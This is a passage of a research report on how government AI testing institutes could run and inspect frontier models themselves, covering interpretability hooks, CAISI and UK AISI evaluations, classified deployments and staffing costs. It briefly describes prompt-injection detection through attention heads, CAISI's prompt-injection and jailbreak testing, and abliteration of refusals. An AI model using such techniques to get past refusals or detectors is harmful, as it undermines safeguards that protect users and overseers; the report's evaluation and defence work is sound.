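The three large models used the layout that vLLM recommends for running a model across several nodes. Kimi K2.5 took little more than twice as long as Gemma, which has about 3 percent as many weights. These times presumably exclude loading, which can take longer than the reported time for a model as large as Kimi K2.5. In multi-node runs, nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory with more than about 100 samples, even on small models, so the developers could not get comparable figures for it.

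This is good evidence that a government team can run probes on trillion-weight models, but weaker evidence about speed. There is no plain vLLM run to compare with, and the 20 percent slowdown on one GPU may not hold on 16. The 371 samples are also a much smaller workload than a long agentic evaluation.

The main limitation of vLLM-Lens is that it reads and changes only the residual stream. A researcher who wants attention scores or the activity of individual experts has to edit the source code. The developers say AI coding agents can add hooks fairly easily because the program is small, but they also found that these agents struggle to reason about vLLM's internals.

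### vLLM Hook and Goodfire's version of SGLang

IBM's vLLM Hook gives access to more of the model. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes three "workers" that run inside vLLM. One captures the activations between layers, one captures attention queries and keys, and one steers the model. A configuration file lists the layers and attention heads to use, and separate programs called analyzers process the saved data.

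One use is detecting prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in outside text to take over the model. For an 8-billion-weight IBM model, the configuration file lists 41 attention heads. The worker saves the queries and keys from these heads, and the analyzer uses them to recalculate the attention scores, which vLLM doesn't store. If the heads' attention to the original instructions is unusually low, the prompt may contain an attack. The list is specific to that model, so someone has to identify the right heads for any other model.

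Yu and colleagues tested an earlier version of vLLM Hook and called it unusable for live service. Even at one request per second, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token as with plain vLLM, and 5 to 8 times as long for each later one. Version 1, from November 2026, builds its operations into the CUDA graphs by default. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining slowdown as small but give no figure. Their examples use small models, whereas published runs of vLLM-Lens have used several nodes. A team with a trillion-weight model should therefore probably start with vLLM-Lens and turn to vLLM Hook if it needs attention scores.

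Goodfire avoided much of the difficulty by reading activations only during prefill. It collected finished texts, ran them through Kimi K2 Thinking as prompts, and saved one layer's residual stream. Its engineers didn't need CUDA graphs, which mainly help decode. They read the stream just after the GPUs had combined their results, so they had no partial results to join. Their version of SGLang ran at 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. Ten nodes processed 3 billion tokens in about six hours and produced about 33 TB of compressed data.

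Goodfire needed that much to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features people can often interpret. A government team can use the same method on a far smaller scale by running its evaluation in an unmodified engine, saving the conversations and replaying them later to read the activations. At Goodfire's speed, one node would replay 10 million tokens in 12 minutes. Replaying can't show how the model would have acted under steering, since that requires generating new text.

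### nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The US government has funded the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared facility based at Northeastern University that hosts large models for researchers. NDIF runs experiments written with nnsight, which the same group develops. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. A few lines of code set three numbers in one layer to 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie".

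nnsight doesn't run those lines immediately. It records them as an "intervention graph", a list of the values to read, the calculations to do and the places to put the results. The researcher can run the graph on a local model or send it to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. Several people can share one copy because the server permits only approved operations and lets nobody change the weights themselves. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, by contrast, lets researchers run any code they like, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. An agency with one expensive copy and several research groups would have good reason to prefer the nnsight arrangement, and the code for running an NDIF server is public.

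NDIF's computing capacity comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* lists nodes with Nvidia H200 and A40 GPUs on NCSA's Delta system. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* reports that NDIF also has a place on DeltaAI, a newer system built on Nvidia's GH200 chips. Researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the service for free.

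The US National Science Foundation announced $9 million for the NDIF project, which also covers training and teaching materials. HigherGov, a database of government awards, shows that the amount committed had risen from $1.6 million to $6.2 million. NDIF's staff list has three software engineers, five professors and an outreach manager. So a small engineering group can run such a service, at least when a supercomputing center supplies and maintains the machines.

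The hosted models are well behind the frontier, though. The largest listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, which has about a seventh as many weights as Kimi K3. NDIF also has no closed models, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a developer could offer the same kind of access without giving up its weights. *eDIF* (2025) reports that a pilot of a European counterpart ran stably overall, but users had long waits to download activations and occasional interruptions.

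Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also looked for signs that engineering problems hold researchers back. They recorded the largest open model in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 percent used models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which random guessing gets 25 percent. Much better open models were available by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the work of fitting experiment code to a model split among many GPUs. This is plausible, but they did not ask researchers for their reasons, and small models are also cheaper and simpler to understand.

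### What an unpublished architecture would break

All these tools have run on open models, whose code anyone can read. If a government received a closed model, the effect would differ from tool to tool:

| Tool | What it depends on | With an unpublished architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | A server that accepts messages and returns tool calls | Works as soon as the server does |
| nnsight | Model code in PyTorch | Works on PyTorch code once researchers know its parts |
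| vLLM-Lens | A vLLM version of the model with an ordinary residual stream | Fails until someone adds the model to vLLM |
| vLLM Hook | The same, with attention layers that it can identify | Also needs a new configuration file |
| TransformerLens | Weights converted to its own standard layout | Fails until someone writes the conversion |
| Existing probes and steering vectors | The activations of one particular model | Useless, so the team has to make new ones |

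The amount of work depends mostly on what the developer provides. If it provides a version of vLLM that runs the model, engineers have to find the layers, attach the hooks to them and confirm what each hook reads. Blum and colleagues place hooks by hand for every new architecture and call this relatively straightforward. Nobody has published how long this takes, but days seem more likely than months.

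If the developer supplies its own engine, the team has to build what vLLM-Lens gets from vLLM, especially the record of which rows belong to which request. Goodfire's shortcuts would help. If the code is in JAX, whether for TPUs or GPUs, none of the PyTorch tools apply. Engineers would have to add the activations to the compiled program's outputs and recompile it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention one JAX library for studying internals, Penzai, but a team would still have to connect it to the model. In a sealed environment like Google's on-premises Gemini, the team can't add hooks at all.

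A tool's code may run on a model with an unusual design and still not produce useful results. vLLM Hook recalculates attention scores, but this would make sense in only 24 of Kimi K3's layers, because the other 69 use linear attention and have no ordinary table of scores. Some experimental models have several parallel residual streams, and a tool that expects one might read the wrong numbers without any error message.

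The team can fall back on the slow, simple version of the model that it builds for its acceptance test. If that version is written in ordinary PyTorch, hooks work on it directly, and the team can replay conversations from the fast engine through it. Even at 100 tokens per second, it would process a million tokens in under three hours. It can also compute the gradients needed for fine-tuning, which serving kernels usually can't.

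The team should run three short checks before relying on any hooks. First, passing the last layer's activations through the model's final steps should reproduce its token probabilities, which shows that the hook reads the right place. Second, a prompt should give the same activations, apart from rounding, whether it runs alone or in a full batch. If it doesn't, the tool is mixing up requests. Third, the model should still pass the replay test against the developer's answers with the hooks on and steering off.

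## Government bodies that have run large models themselves

Government bodies have run large models both to test them and to use them in their work. The official testing institutes in the United States and Britain run open-weight models to find out what the models can do. American nuclear laboratories use a closed model for classified research, and Microsoft has built an isolated system for US intelligence agencies. The table lists the five cases with the most public detail.

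| Model | Purpose | Hardware | Who set it up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Testing | Cloud H200s and B200s | CAISI | Results within a month of release |
| GLM-5.2 | Testing | Cloud H200s, B200s and B300s | CAISI | Final report at least a month after release |
| Kimi K3 | Testing | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | First results a week after launch |
| OpenAI o3 | Classified research | Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer | OpenAI, apparently with Microsoft | Seven months from agreement to announcement |
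| A GPT-4 model | Intelligence work | Microsoft's isolated cloud | Microsoft | 18 months |

### CAISI's copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI tested the model that month and published its results on May 1, so the agency had at most a month to get the model running, test it and write up the results. This is good evidence that a government team can run a very large open model soon after its release.

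CAISI served V4 Pro from H200 and B200 GPUs in the cloud. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, according to the title of Shan and colleagues' article. At 8 bits each, the weights would need two eight-GPU nodes of either chip, and at 4 bits they would fit on one. CAISI has not disclosed how many GPUs or which inference engine it used, how many people did the work, or how long they took to get a first correct answer.

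The team had several advantages. vLLM and SGLang could run V4 Pro on Nvidia GPUs from the day of its release. DeepSeek had published its recommended settings and a GPQA-Diamond score that CAISI could use to check its copy. For tasks that need tools, CAISI used Inspect's standard agent. Of these, the team would have had only Inspect if the weights had been closed and the developer had not helped.

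CAISI evaluated the model on nine benchmarks:

- hacking: CTF-Archive-Diamond
- software engineering: SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench
- science: FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond
- abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2
- mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025, PUMaC 2024 and SMT 2025

PortBench is an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it, compared with 60 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's own results had suggested the two models were about equally capable. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's figures implied a gap of about two months.

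### A score calculated from part of a benchmark

CAISI ran only some of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro. It estimated a score of 32 percent for the full set using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ:

*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))*

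A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. The chance is 73 percent if the task is one unit easier and 27 percent if it is one unit harder.

The results of other models show how difficult each task is. In a made-up example that gives the same score as CAISI's, 100 of the challenges have a difficulty of 0 and the other 185 have a difficulty of 2. A new model tries only the 100 easier ones and solves 60, which corresponds to a capability of about 0.4. The formula then gives it a 17 percent chance of solving each harder challenge, so it would be expected to solve about 31 of them. The estimated total is 91 out of 285, or 32 percent. CAISI has not published how many challenges it ran, which ones, or why it did not run the rest.

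The method assumes that one number describes how good a model is at every task, so it could miss a serving fault that affects only long conversations if the team ran mostly short challenges. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) repeats the estimate in a table of later results, where it is the only score without a margin of error.

Results can also be incomplete for reasons other than self-hosting. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of a cost comparison because of technical problems in its run of GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model.

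### GLM-5.2 on CAISI's servers

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's assessment is dated July 8 but includes a stock-market figure from July 17, so the final version came out at least a month after the model.

For this assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, as it had done with DeepSeek's models. It did not send any tests to Z.ai, DeepSeek or other companies that host their models, which kept its unpublished test questions away from the developers.

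Z.ai had published both 16-bit and 8-bit weights, so CAISI first had to decide which version of the model to treat as the original. It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that one to customers, according to a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, partly to make sure that the lower precision had not made the model much worse.

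The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. On the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. A team that did not know about this prompt could easily have blamed the lower scores on a fault in its copy of the model or a real weakness in the model itself.

With its own copy, CAISI could test the model's resistance to attacks and misuse as well as its capability. It measured how well the model resisted prompt injection through emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, it chose the best of 31 public attacks and also used an automated system to develop new ones. In another test, it sent 30 malicious cyber requests with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, but it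 never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit.

CAISI warns that the developers' APIs could give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. CAISI's setup had none of the filters that a company might add to its own service, so it was closer to what someone who downloads the model would get.

In all the tests it reports, CAISI used the model as a customer would, through prompts and tool calls. CAISI notes that people can suppress an open model's refusals by editing its weights, a technique called abliteration, but it did not test any model altered this way. It therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. CAISI has not said whether it left out white-box tests by choice or because it lacked the time or the software.

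CAISI's evaluation of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, contains less information about the setup. Moonshot AI released the model on November 6, 2025, and CAISI published its results on December 12. The results cover eight capability benchmarks and a test of political censorship in four languages. CAISI did not disclose where the model ran, so this is not a confirmed case of self-hosting.

### UK AISI's tests and the load from long agent tasks

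UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the same two open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. According to a footnote, the institute did not use the developers' own services, so it may have run the models itself or used another hosting company. UK AISI has run large open models itself for other research, when it tested vLLM-Lens on Isambard with models of up to a trillion weights.

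The hacking tests show how much text an evaluation server may have to process. UK AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or up to 875 million in all. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, or up to a billion in all.

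Most of these tokens are repeats. An agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the server after every tool call. Suppose that it makes 50 calls, writing 2,000 tokens and getting 2,000 back each time. If the original instructions are short, the server receives

*4,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 4.9 million*

input tokens over the whole task, but only about 196,000 of them are new. An engine that keeps the earlier part of the conversation in its KV cache has to process each new token only once, which reduces the reading by a factor of 25.

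CAISI takes this repetition into account when it sets token limits. It counts output tokens in full, adds 23 percent of the unique input tokens, and adds 2 percent of all input tokens, including repeats. The task in the example would use

*100,000 + 0.23 × 196,000 + 0.02 × 4,900,000 ≈ 243,000*

weighted tokens, about a quarter of CAISI's limit for one hacking challenge. If a model used the whole limit on all 285 challenges, the benchmark would take 285 million weighted tokens.

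UK AISI's cost estimates also suggest that most of the text is repeated. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run of The Last Ones with V4 Pro would cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices. A few months earlier, CAISI had recorded those prices as $1.74 per million new input tokens and $0.0145 per million reused ones. At the prices CAISI recorded, 100 million new tokens would cost $174 and 100 million reused tokens $1.45, so almost all the tokens in the run must have been reused.

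A self-hosting team should therefore confirm that its engine reuses earlier text before starting a long agent evaluation. Kummer's node of eight B300s processed 21,500 prompt tokens per second with Kimi K3. Without reuse, it would need about 13 hours just to process a billion prompt tokens, and probably longer because attention slows on long prompts.

Neither institute has published what it paid for its own computing. CAISI's cost comparison uses the developers' prices per token, and UK AISI warns that its real costs may have been different. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

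### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, before the weights were published. UK AISI and CAISI say they ran only a selection of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They do not say what those specifics were, who hosted the model or which tests they left out.

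They did run The Last Ones ten times, with the usual limit of 100 million tokens per run. K3 completed the whole attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The hosting arrangement was therefore good enough for at least some very long agent tasks.

The smaller selection made K3's overall cyber rating less certain. The institutes based the rating on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, while other models' ratings came from more tasks in more areas. K3's confidence interval was therefore wider. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. If the institutes had also run the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive, and each task were equally informative, the interval would have been about a third as wide:

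*√(41 ÷ 326) ≈ 0.35*

The interval also doesn't measure how well K3 would have done at other kinds of hacking, because all 41 tasks involve flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model could be unusually good or bad at these tasks compared with its other abilities, and repeating them would not reveal that.

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench results also differ between the two reports. The report by UK AISI and CAISI gives 24 percent, while CAISI's earlier report gives 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The difference is almost three times that error. Neither report explains it, but CAISI had rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect for the earlier test, and the different setup could account for the gap.

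The institutes do not appear to have published a fuller test on the released weights. When they updated the assessment on August 12, more than two weeks after the weights came out, they still called it preliminary. CAISI had access to a suitable kind of chip, since it had already used B300s for GLM-5.2 and one node of eight B300s is just enough to run K3.

Political decisions may also explain the lack of a later report. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce on August 13 about press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing some model assessments. He also noted that CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one of them after four days in the job. The lack of a published test is therefore weak evidence about whether CAISI could run K3.

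### OpenAI's o3 on a Los Alamos supercomputer

The most prominent case of a closed model on a government's own machine is OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a New Mexico laboratory that designs and maintains nuclear weapons. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to put OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, and move the machine to a classified network. Researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share Venado.

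The weights for OpenAI's o3 arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025. OpenAI brought them in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado's classified network. The whole process had taken seven months, at most four of them after the weights arrived.

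Accounts of those four months differ. Vox reported that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research and that Venado moved to the secure network in August. Los Alamos said only that the move happened "earlier this year". It is therefore unclear whether o3 was already answering questions in June or July, or how much of the time the engineers spent on the model rather than on the move.

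OpenAI probably did most of the work on the model. In January, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft and deploy a model on Venado. In December, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirmed that it had. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published how many engineers took part, what Microsoft contributed or which jobs the laboratory's staff did.

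The hardware was fairly convenient for OpenAI. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an Arm processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Engineers would have to compile some of the software for Arm, because most GPU servers use Intel or AMD processors, but they could keep using Nvidia's kernels. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a copy probably needs only a small part of the machine. Hyperstack ran the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, and Venado has 80 times as many GPUs.

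Users reach the model through a chat interface on their desktop computers. Los Alamos listed the aging of plutonium and protection against biological threats among the model's uses. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that people came to depend on the tool surprisingly quickly.

When Venado moved to the classified network, several unclassified projects lost access to it. This was one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work. A government that wants to test a model with classified questions may face the same problem, because a machine that holds classified data can't easily go back to open research between tests.

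Security also limits who can fix the model. Los Alamos's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI can't log in from its offices to correct a fault or install an update. Under the January agreement, OpenAI promised that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. An engineer repairing the serving software on the classified network would presumably need a clearance too, and few people are likely to have both a clearance and enough knowledge of OpenAI's software.

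### GPT-4 on an isolated intelligence network

Microsoft had put a closed OpenAI model on an isolated government network a year earlier. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that a model based on GPT-4 had gone live in early May 2024 on a cloud that only the US government could reach. Microsoft had spent 18 months working on the system, which included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said his team had not been sure how to go about it when they started in 2022.

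It is hard to tell from the 18 months how long the model itself took. The project began around November 2022, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public. Microsoft had to rebuild a machine and get a cloud service to work without the internet, and Manson doesn't break down the time. The 18 months also exclude the testing and accreditation that the intelligence agencies still had to complete before they could use the system for real work. After that, about 10,000 people would in theory be able to use it.

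The model was static, so it could read users' files but could not learn from them. Chappell said this would prevent secret information from becoming part of the model and appearing in answers to other users.

An agency can have its own copy of a service without handling any weights. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, the lab set up its own instance of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Azure cloud so that employees could ask sensitive but unclassified questions. A Sandia project manager led development of the web interface, but Microsoft's cloud provided the infrastructure for the model, so this was a much smaller engineering job than running o3 on Venado.

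### Why the classified cases are a weak guide to testing

In all the cases with a known host, the division of work depended on whether the weights were open or closed. CAISI ran open weights itself, using public documentation and software. For closed weights, the developer or its partner did at least a large part of the engineering, as Google does when it supplies Gemini for customers' own servers. This arrangement is sensible for both sides, but it means that neither the Los Alamos case nor the Microsoft project shows how long a government team would take to get closed weights running by itself.

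The classified systems also had a different purpose. A physicist at Los Alamos can check o3's answers against a simulation or an experiment, so the model can be useful even if the copy is slightly worse than OpenAI's own. A testing team can't accept a worse copy because it could produce false negatives. No one has published a comparison between the o3 on Venado and the one OpenAI serves to customers. There is no public sign that the laboratories can read the model's activations, fine-tune it or turn off its refusals.

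The seven months at Los Alamos and the 18 months at Microsoft could therefore be too long or too short as estimates for a testing project. Both periods included work on secure networks and security procedures, and Microsoft's also included a hardware overhaul. A team testing a closed model on an ordinary private cluster could avoid much of this work. But it would need an evaluation harness, a thorough comparison with the original and perhaps tools for reading activations, which a chat service doesn't need.

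A government could ask a developer to install its model for testing, as OpenAI installed o3 for research. CAISI's work on open models suggests that officials could then run the evaluations themselves, since Inspect needs only a working server. The main gains would be that officials could keep their questions secret and hold one version fixed for as long as they needed. They would not necessarily gain access to stronger versions of the model. CAISI already tests some closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, through cloud services with the outer safeguards switched off.

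The testers would still have to check the copy against the original, because the developer's engineers would choose the files, number format and default settings. For an unreleased model, the reference answers for that check would come from the company that installed the copy.

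## Estimating the staff, computing power and time before a first experiment

CAISI, UK AISI and OpenAI have not published staffing figures or costs for their installations, so an estimate has to combine the agencies' known resources with reported times for similar engineering work.

### What the testing bodies have to work with

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best equipped, listing more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. According to AISI's *Software Engineer* advert, its Core Technology Team hosts large open-weight models for evaluations and develops Inspect. AISI's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* advert is for a technical lead whose work includes protecting "high-capability model weights", GPU machines and inference services. Public weights need little protection against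 theft, so AISI may hold, or expect to hold, some that aren't public.

CAISI is much smaller. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work carries the old name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The think tank IFP's figure for fiscal 2026 is about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund.

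The center's funding could soon rise. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for it, according to IFP. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needs. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire.

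More money would not immediately produce more engineers. CAISSI's careers page, updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams, none of which is hiring. One team builds infrastructure for large, fast evaluations, but no team description mentions running model servers.

The European Union's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that two earlier hiring rounds brought in 27 technology specialists. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the two units that enforce the EU's AI law.

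The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists about 40 more posts, some of them for lawyers and administrators. The technical posts include specialists in accelerators and inference infrastructure, and in the security of model weights. Applications closed on September 8, 2026 for jobs that become available during 2027, so a successful candidate could start 4 to 16 months after the deadline. The first contract lasts one year.

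A much smaller organization can also work with large models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute with just over 30 staff, advertised for an infrastructure engineer to manage a GPU cluster on which its researchers train open-weight frontier models across several nodes.

### What an engineer and a node cost

IFP's budget for CAISI gives a reasonable estimate of what a government engineer costs. It multiplies a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, by 1.8 to cover benefits and other operating costs, for a total of about $350,000 a year, or $29,000 a month. IFP adds that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than $195,200 to compete with industry. In Britain, AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its cyber team offers £65,000 to £145,000. Engineers who can write kernels for a new model will probably be among the hardest to hire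 at these salaries.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. It sets computing at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overhead, and outside contracts and grants at 10 percent, so computing would get

*$84 million × 0.08 ÷ 1.18 = $5.7 million*

At the $56.79 an hour that Kummer paid for a node of eight B300s, this would keep 11 nodes running all year. IFP's minimal version of the center, at $26 million, would have about $1.8 million for computing, enough for three or four nodes. Even that is enough to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so staff is the tighter limit.

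### Three cases

The effort depends mainly on what arrives with the weights:

- **Case A:** the team downloads open weights that a public engine already supports and runs them on rented GPUs.
- **Case B:** a developer delivers closed weights with serving software that runs on the agency's GPUs.
- **Case C:** the closed weights come from a developer that serves the model on TPUs or Trainium, and the agency gets no serving code.

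The estimates below assume that the agency already employs the people, has any agreement it needs and can get the machines immediately. Because developers don't publish the sizes of closed models, all three cases assume a model about as large as K3. Costs are based on $29,000 per person-month and $56.79 per node-hour. An asterisk marks an inference for which no reported case gives a direct figure.

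| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | 2–4* | 4–7* | 8–15* |
| Calendar time | 2–6 weeks | 2–5 months* | 4–9 months* |
| Person-months | 1–6* | 8–35* | 32–135* |
| Nodes of eight B300s | 1–2 | 2–8* | 4–16* |
| Node rental | $19,000–$115,000 | $170,000–$1.7 million | $660,000–$6 million |
| Staff cost | $29,000–$175,000 | $230,000–$1 million | $930,000–$3.9 million |
| Total | $50,000–$290,000 | $400,000–$2.7 million | $1.6–$9.9 million |

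The rental figures assume that the team keeps all its nodes for the whole period. A team that rents most of them only near the end would pay much less.

### Open weights with public support

Case A has the best evidence. CAISI published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks within a month of the model's release. Kummer had K3 running two days after its weights came out, and Umans AI made it generally available within a week. The K3 examples show how quickly experienced people can start a server. CAISI's month also includes checking the copy, running the tests and writing up the results.

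The two-week minimum is an inference from these cases. It allows a few days to start the engine, a few more to compare the copy with the developer's public service, and a week to run the test and read the transcripts. Six weeks allows for delays if a new team has to wait for a driver update or repeat a test after finding a fault.

Two people could do the work if one handles the machines and the engine and the other handles the evaluation harness and the acceptance test. A team of four would add a security engineer and a researcher to design the experiment. One B300 node is the smallest published setup for K3, and a second node lets the team try a new configuration without interrupting a test.

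The team could build on UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, which contains parts of the software and methods behind the institute's evaluations.

### Closed weights with the developer's software

In case B, the developer has already done most of the difficult engineering. The agency still has to build a private network, install the software, check the copy's outputs against reference answers and connect the harness.

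At the fast end, Google has packaged Gemini so that a technician can install it on a customer's server after a 15-minute hardware check. A developer that has never packaged its model would need longer. At Los Alamos, the announcement that o3 was running on the classified network came at most four months after its weights arrived. The estimate of two to five months before a first experiment is inferred from these two cases, neither of which was a testing project.

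The smallest team would have one engineer each for infrastructure, inference, evaluation and security. The largest would have one inference engineer and two of each of the others. The developer would probably also have to assign one to three of its own engineers, whose pay isn't in the table.

How many nodes K3 needs depends on the number format of its weights. It fits on one node at 4 bits but needs three at 16 bits. Two nodes could hold a fast copy and a separate copy to check it against, while eight could hold two 16-bit copies with some room for long prompts.

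### Closed weights without serving code

The estimate for case C assumes that the developer at least describes the architecture and supplies reference activations. The work would have four stages, with durations that are all inferences:

1. Engineers write a simple version of the model in PyTorch and convert the weights to its layout (one to two months).
2. They compare it with the developer's activations, layer by layer, until the two agree (two weeks to two months).
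3. They add the model to a fast engine and write any kernels it lacks (six weeks to three months).
4. They test the fast version, connect the harness and run the experiment (one to two months).

The team would need two to four engineers for the model code, one to three for kernels and two for infrastructure. It would also need one or two people each for evaluation, for security, and for managing the project and designing the experiment.

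Two reported efforts suggest how much work the third stage takes. Google's port of Qwen3.5 to TPUs took "hundreds of engineering hours". Five hundred hours would be about three person-months, but the work was done by TPU specialists who had the original code. LMSYS named 21 SGLang engineers and contributors for its ten-week effort to match DeepSeek's speed. If all of them had worked full time, which is unlikely, that would be 48 person-months, mostly spent on speed that an evaluation team doesn't need.

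Even 32 person-months could therefore be too high for a model made of familiar parts, but the kernels alone might take most of the nine months if the design is unusual. If the team has neither a description of the architecture nor any reference outputs, I see no defensible upper limit, because the team couldn't tell when it had finished.

The developer could prevent much of this work by providing its model code and a few weeks of an engineer's time, which would nearly eliminate the first two stages. An agency negotiating for weights should treat the code, reference outputs and engineering help as part of the delivery.

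CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year. Case A would take at most 3 percent of that, case B between 4 and 27 percent, and case C between 16 percent and nearly all of it. UK AISI could afford any of the three, but case C might occupy a tenth or more of its technical staff for months.

An agency without the right people would also need time to hire them. Judging by the European timetable, hiring would take 4 to 16 months, which is longer than the engineering takes in case A and possibly in all three cases.

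### One test of a billion tokens

The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, shows how much computing an experiment can use once the model is running. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. A model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, so the full test can use a billion tokens.

Suppose the team runs all ten attempts at once with K3 on one B300 node. As in the earlier example, each call to the model produces 2,000 tokens of output and brings back 2,000 tokens of results, and the agent starts again with an almost empty context after 50 calls. Those 50 calls use 5 million tokens, nearly all of them repeated from earlier calls, so an attempt of 100 million tokens consists of 20 such rounds, or 1,000 calls.

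The model then writes 2 percent of the billion tokens. About 4 percent are new input, and the engine can reuse its stored results for the other 94 percent. If each attempt gets 50 tokens per second and each command takes 10 seconds to run, the time is

*writing: 2 million ÷ 50 = 40,000 seconds, or 11.1 hours*

*reading: 39 million ÷ 21,500 = 1,800 seconds, or 0.5 hours*

*commands: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours*

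The ten attempts write at the same time, so the first line counts the tokens of only one. They share the node's reading speed, so the second line counts the new input of all ten. Kummer measured the reading speed. The writing speed is inferred from published results for K3, which show about 100 tokens per second for a single user and over 900 in total under heavier loads.

| Assumptions | Elapsed hours | GPU-hours | Cost |
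|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14 | 115 | $820 |
| The engine doesn't reuse earlier text | 27 | 212 | $1,500 |
| The model writes 10 percent of the tokens | 60 | 480 | $3,400 |
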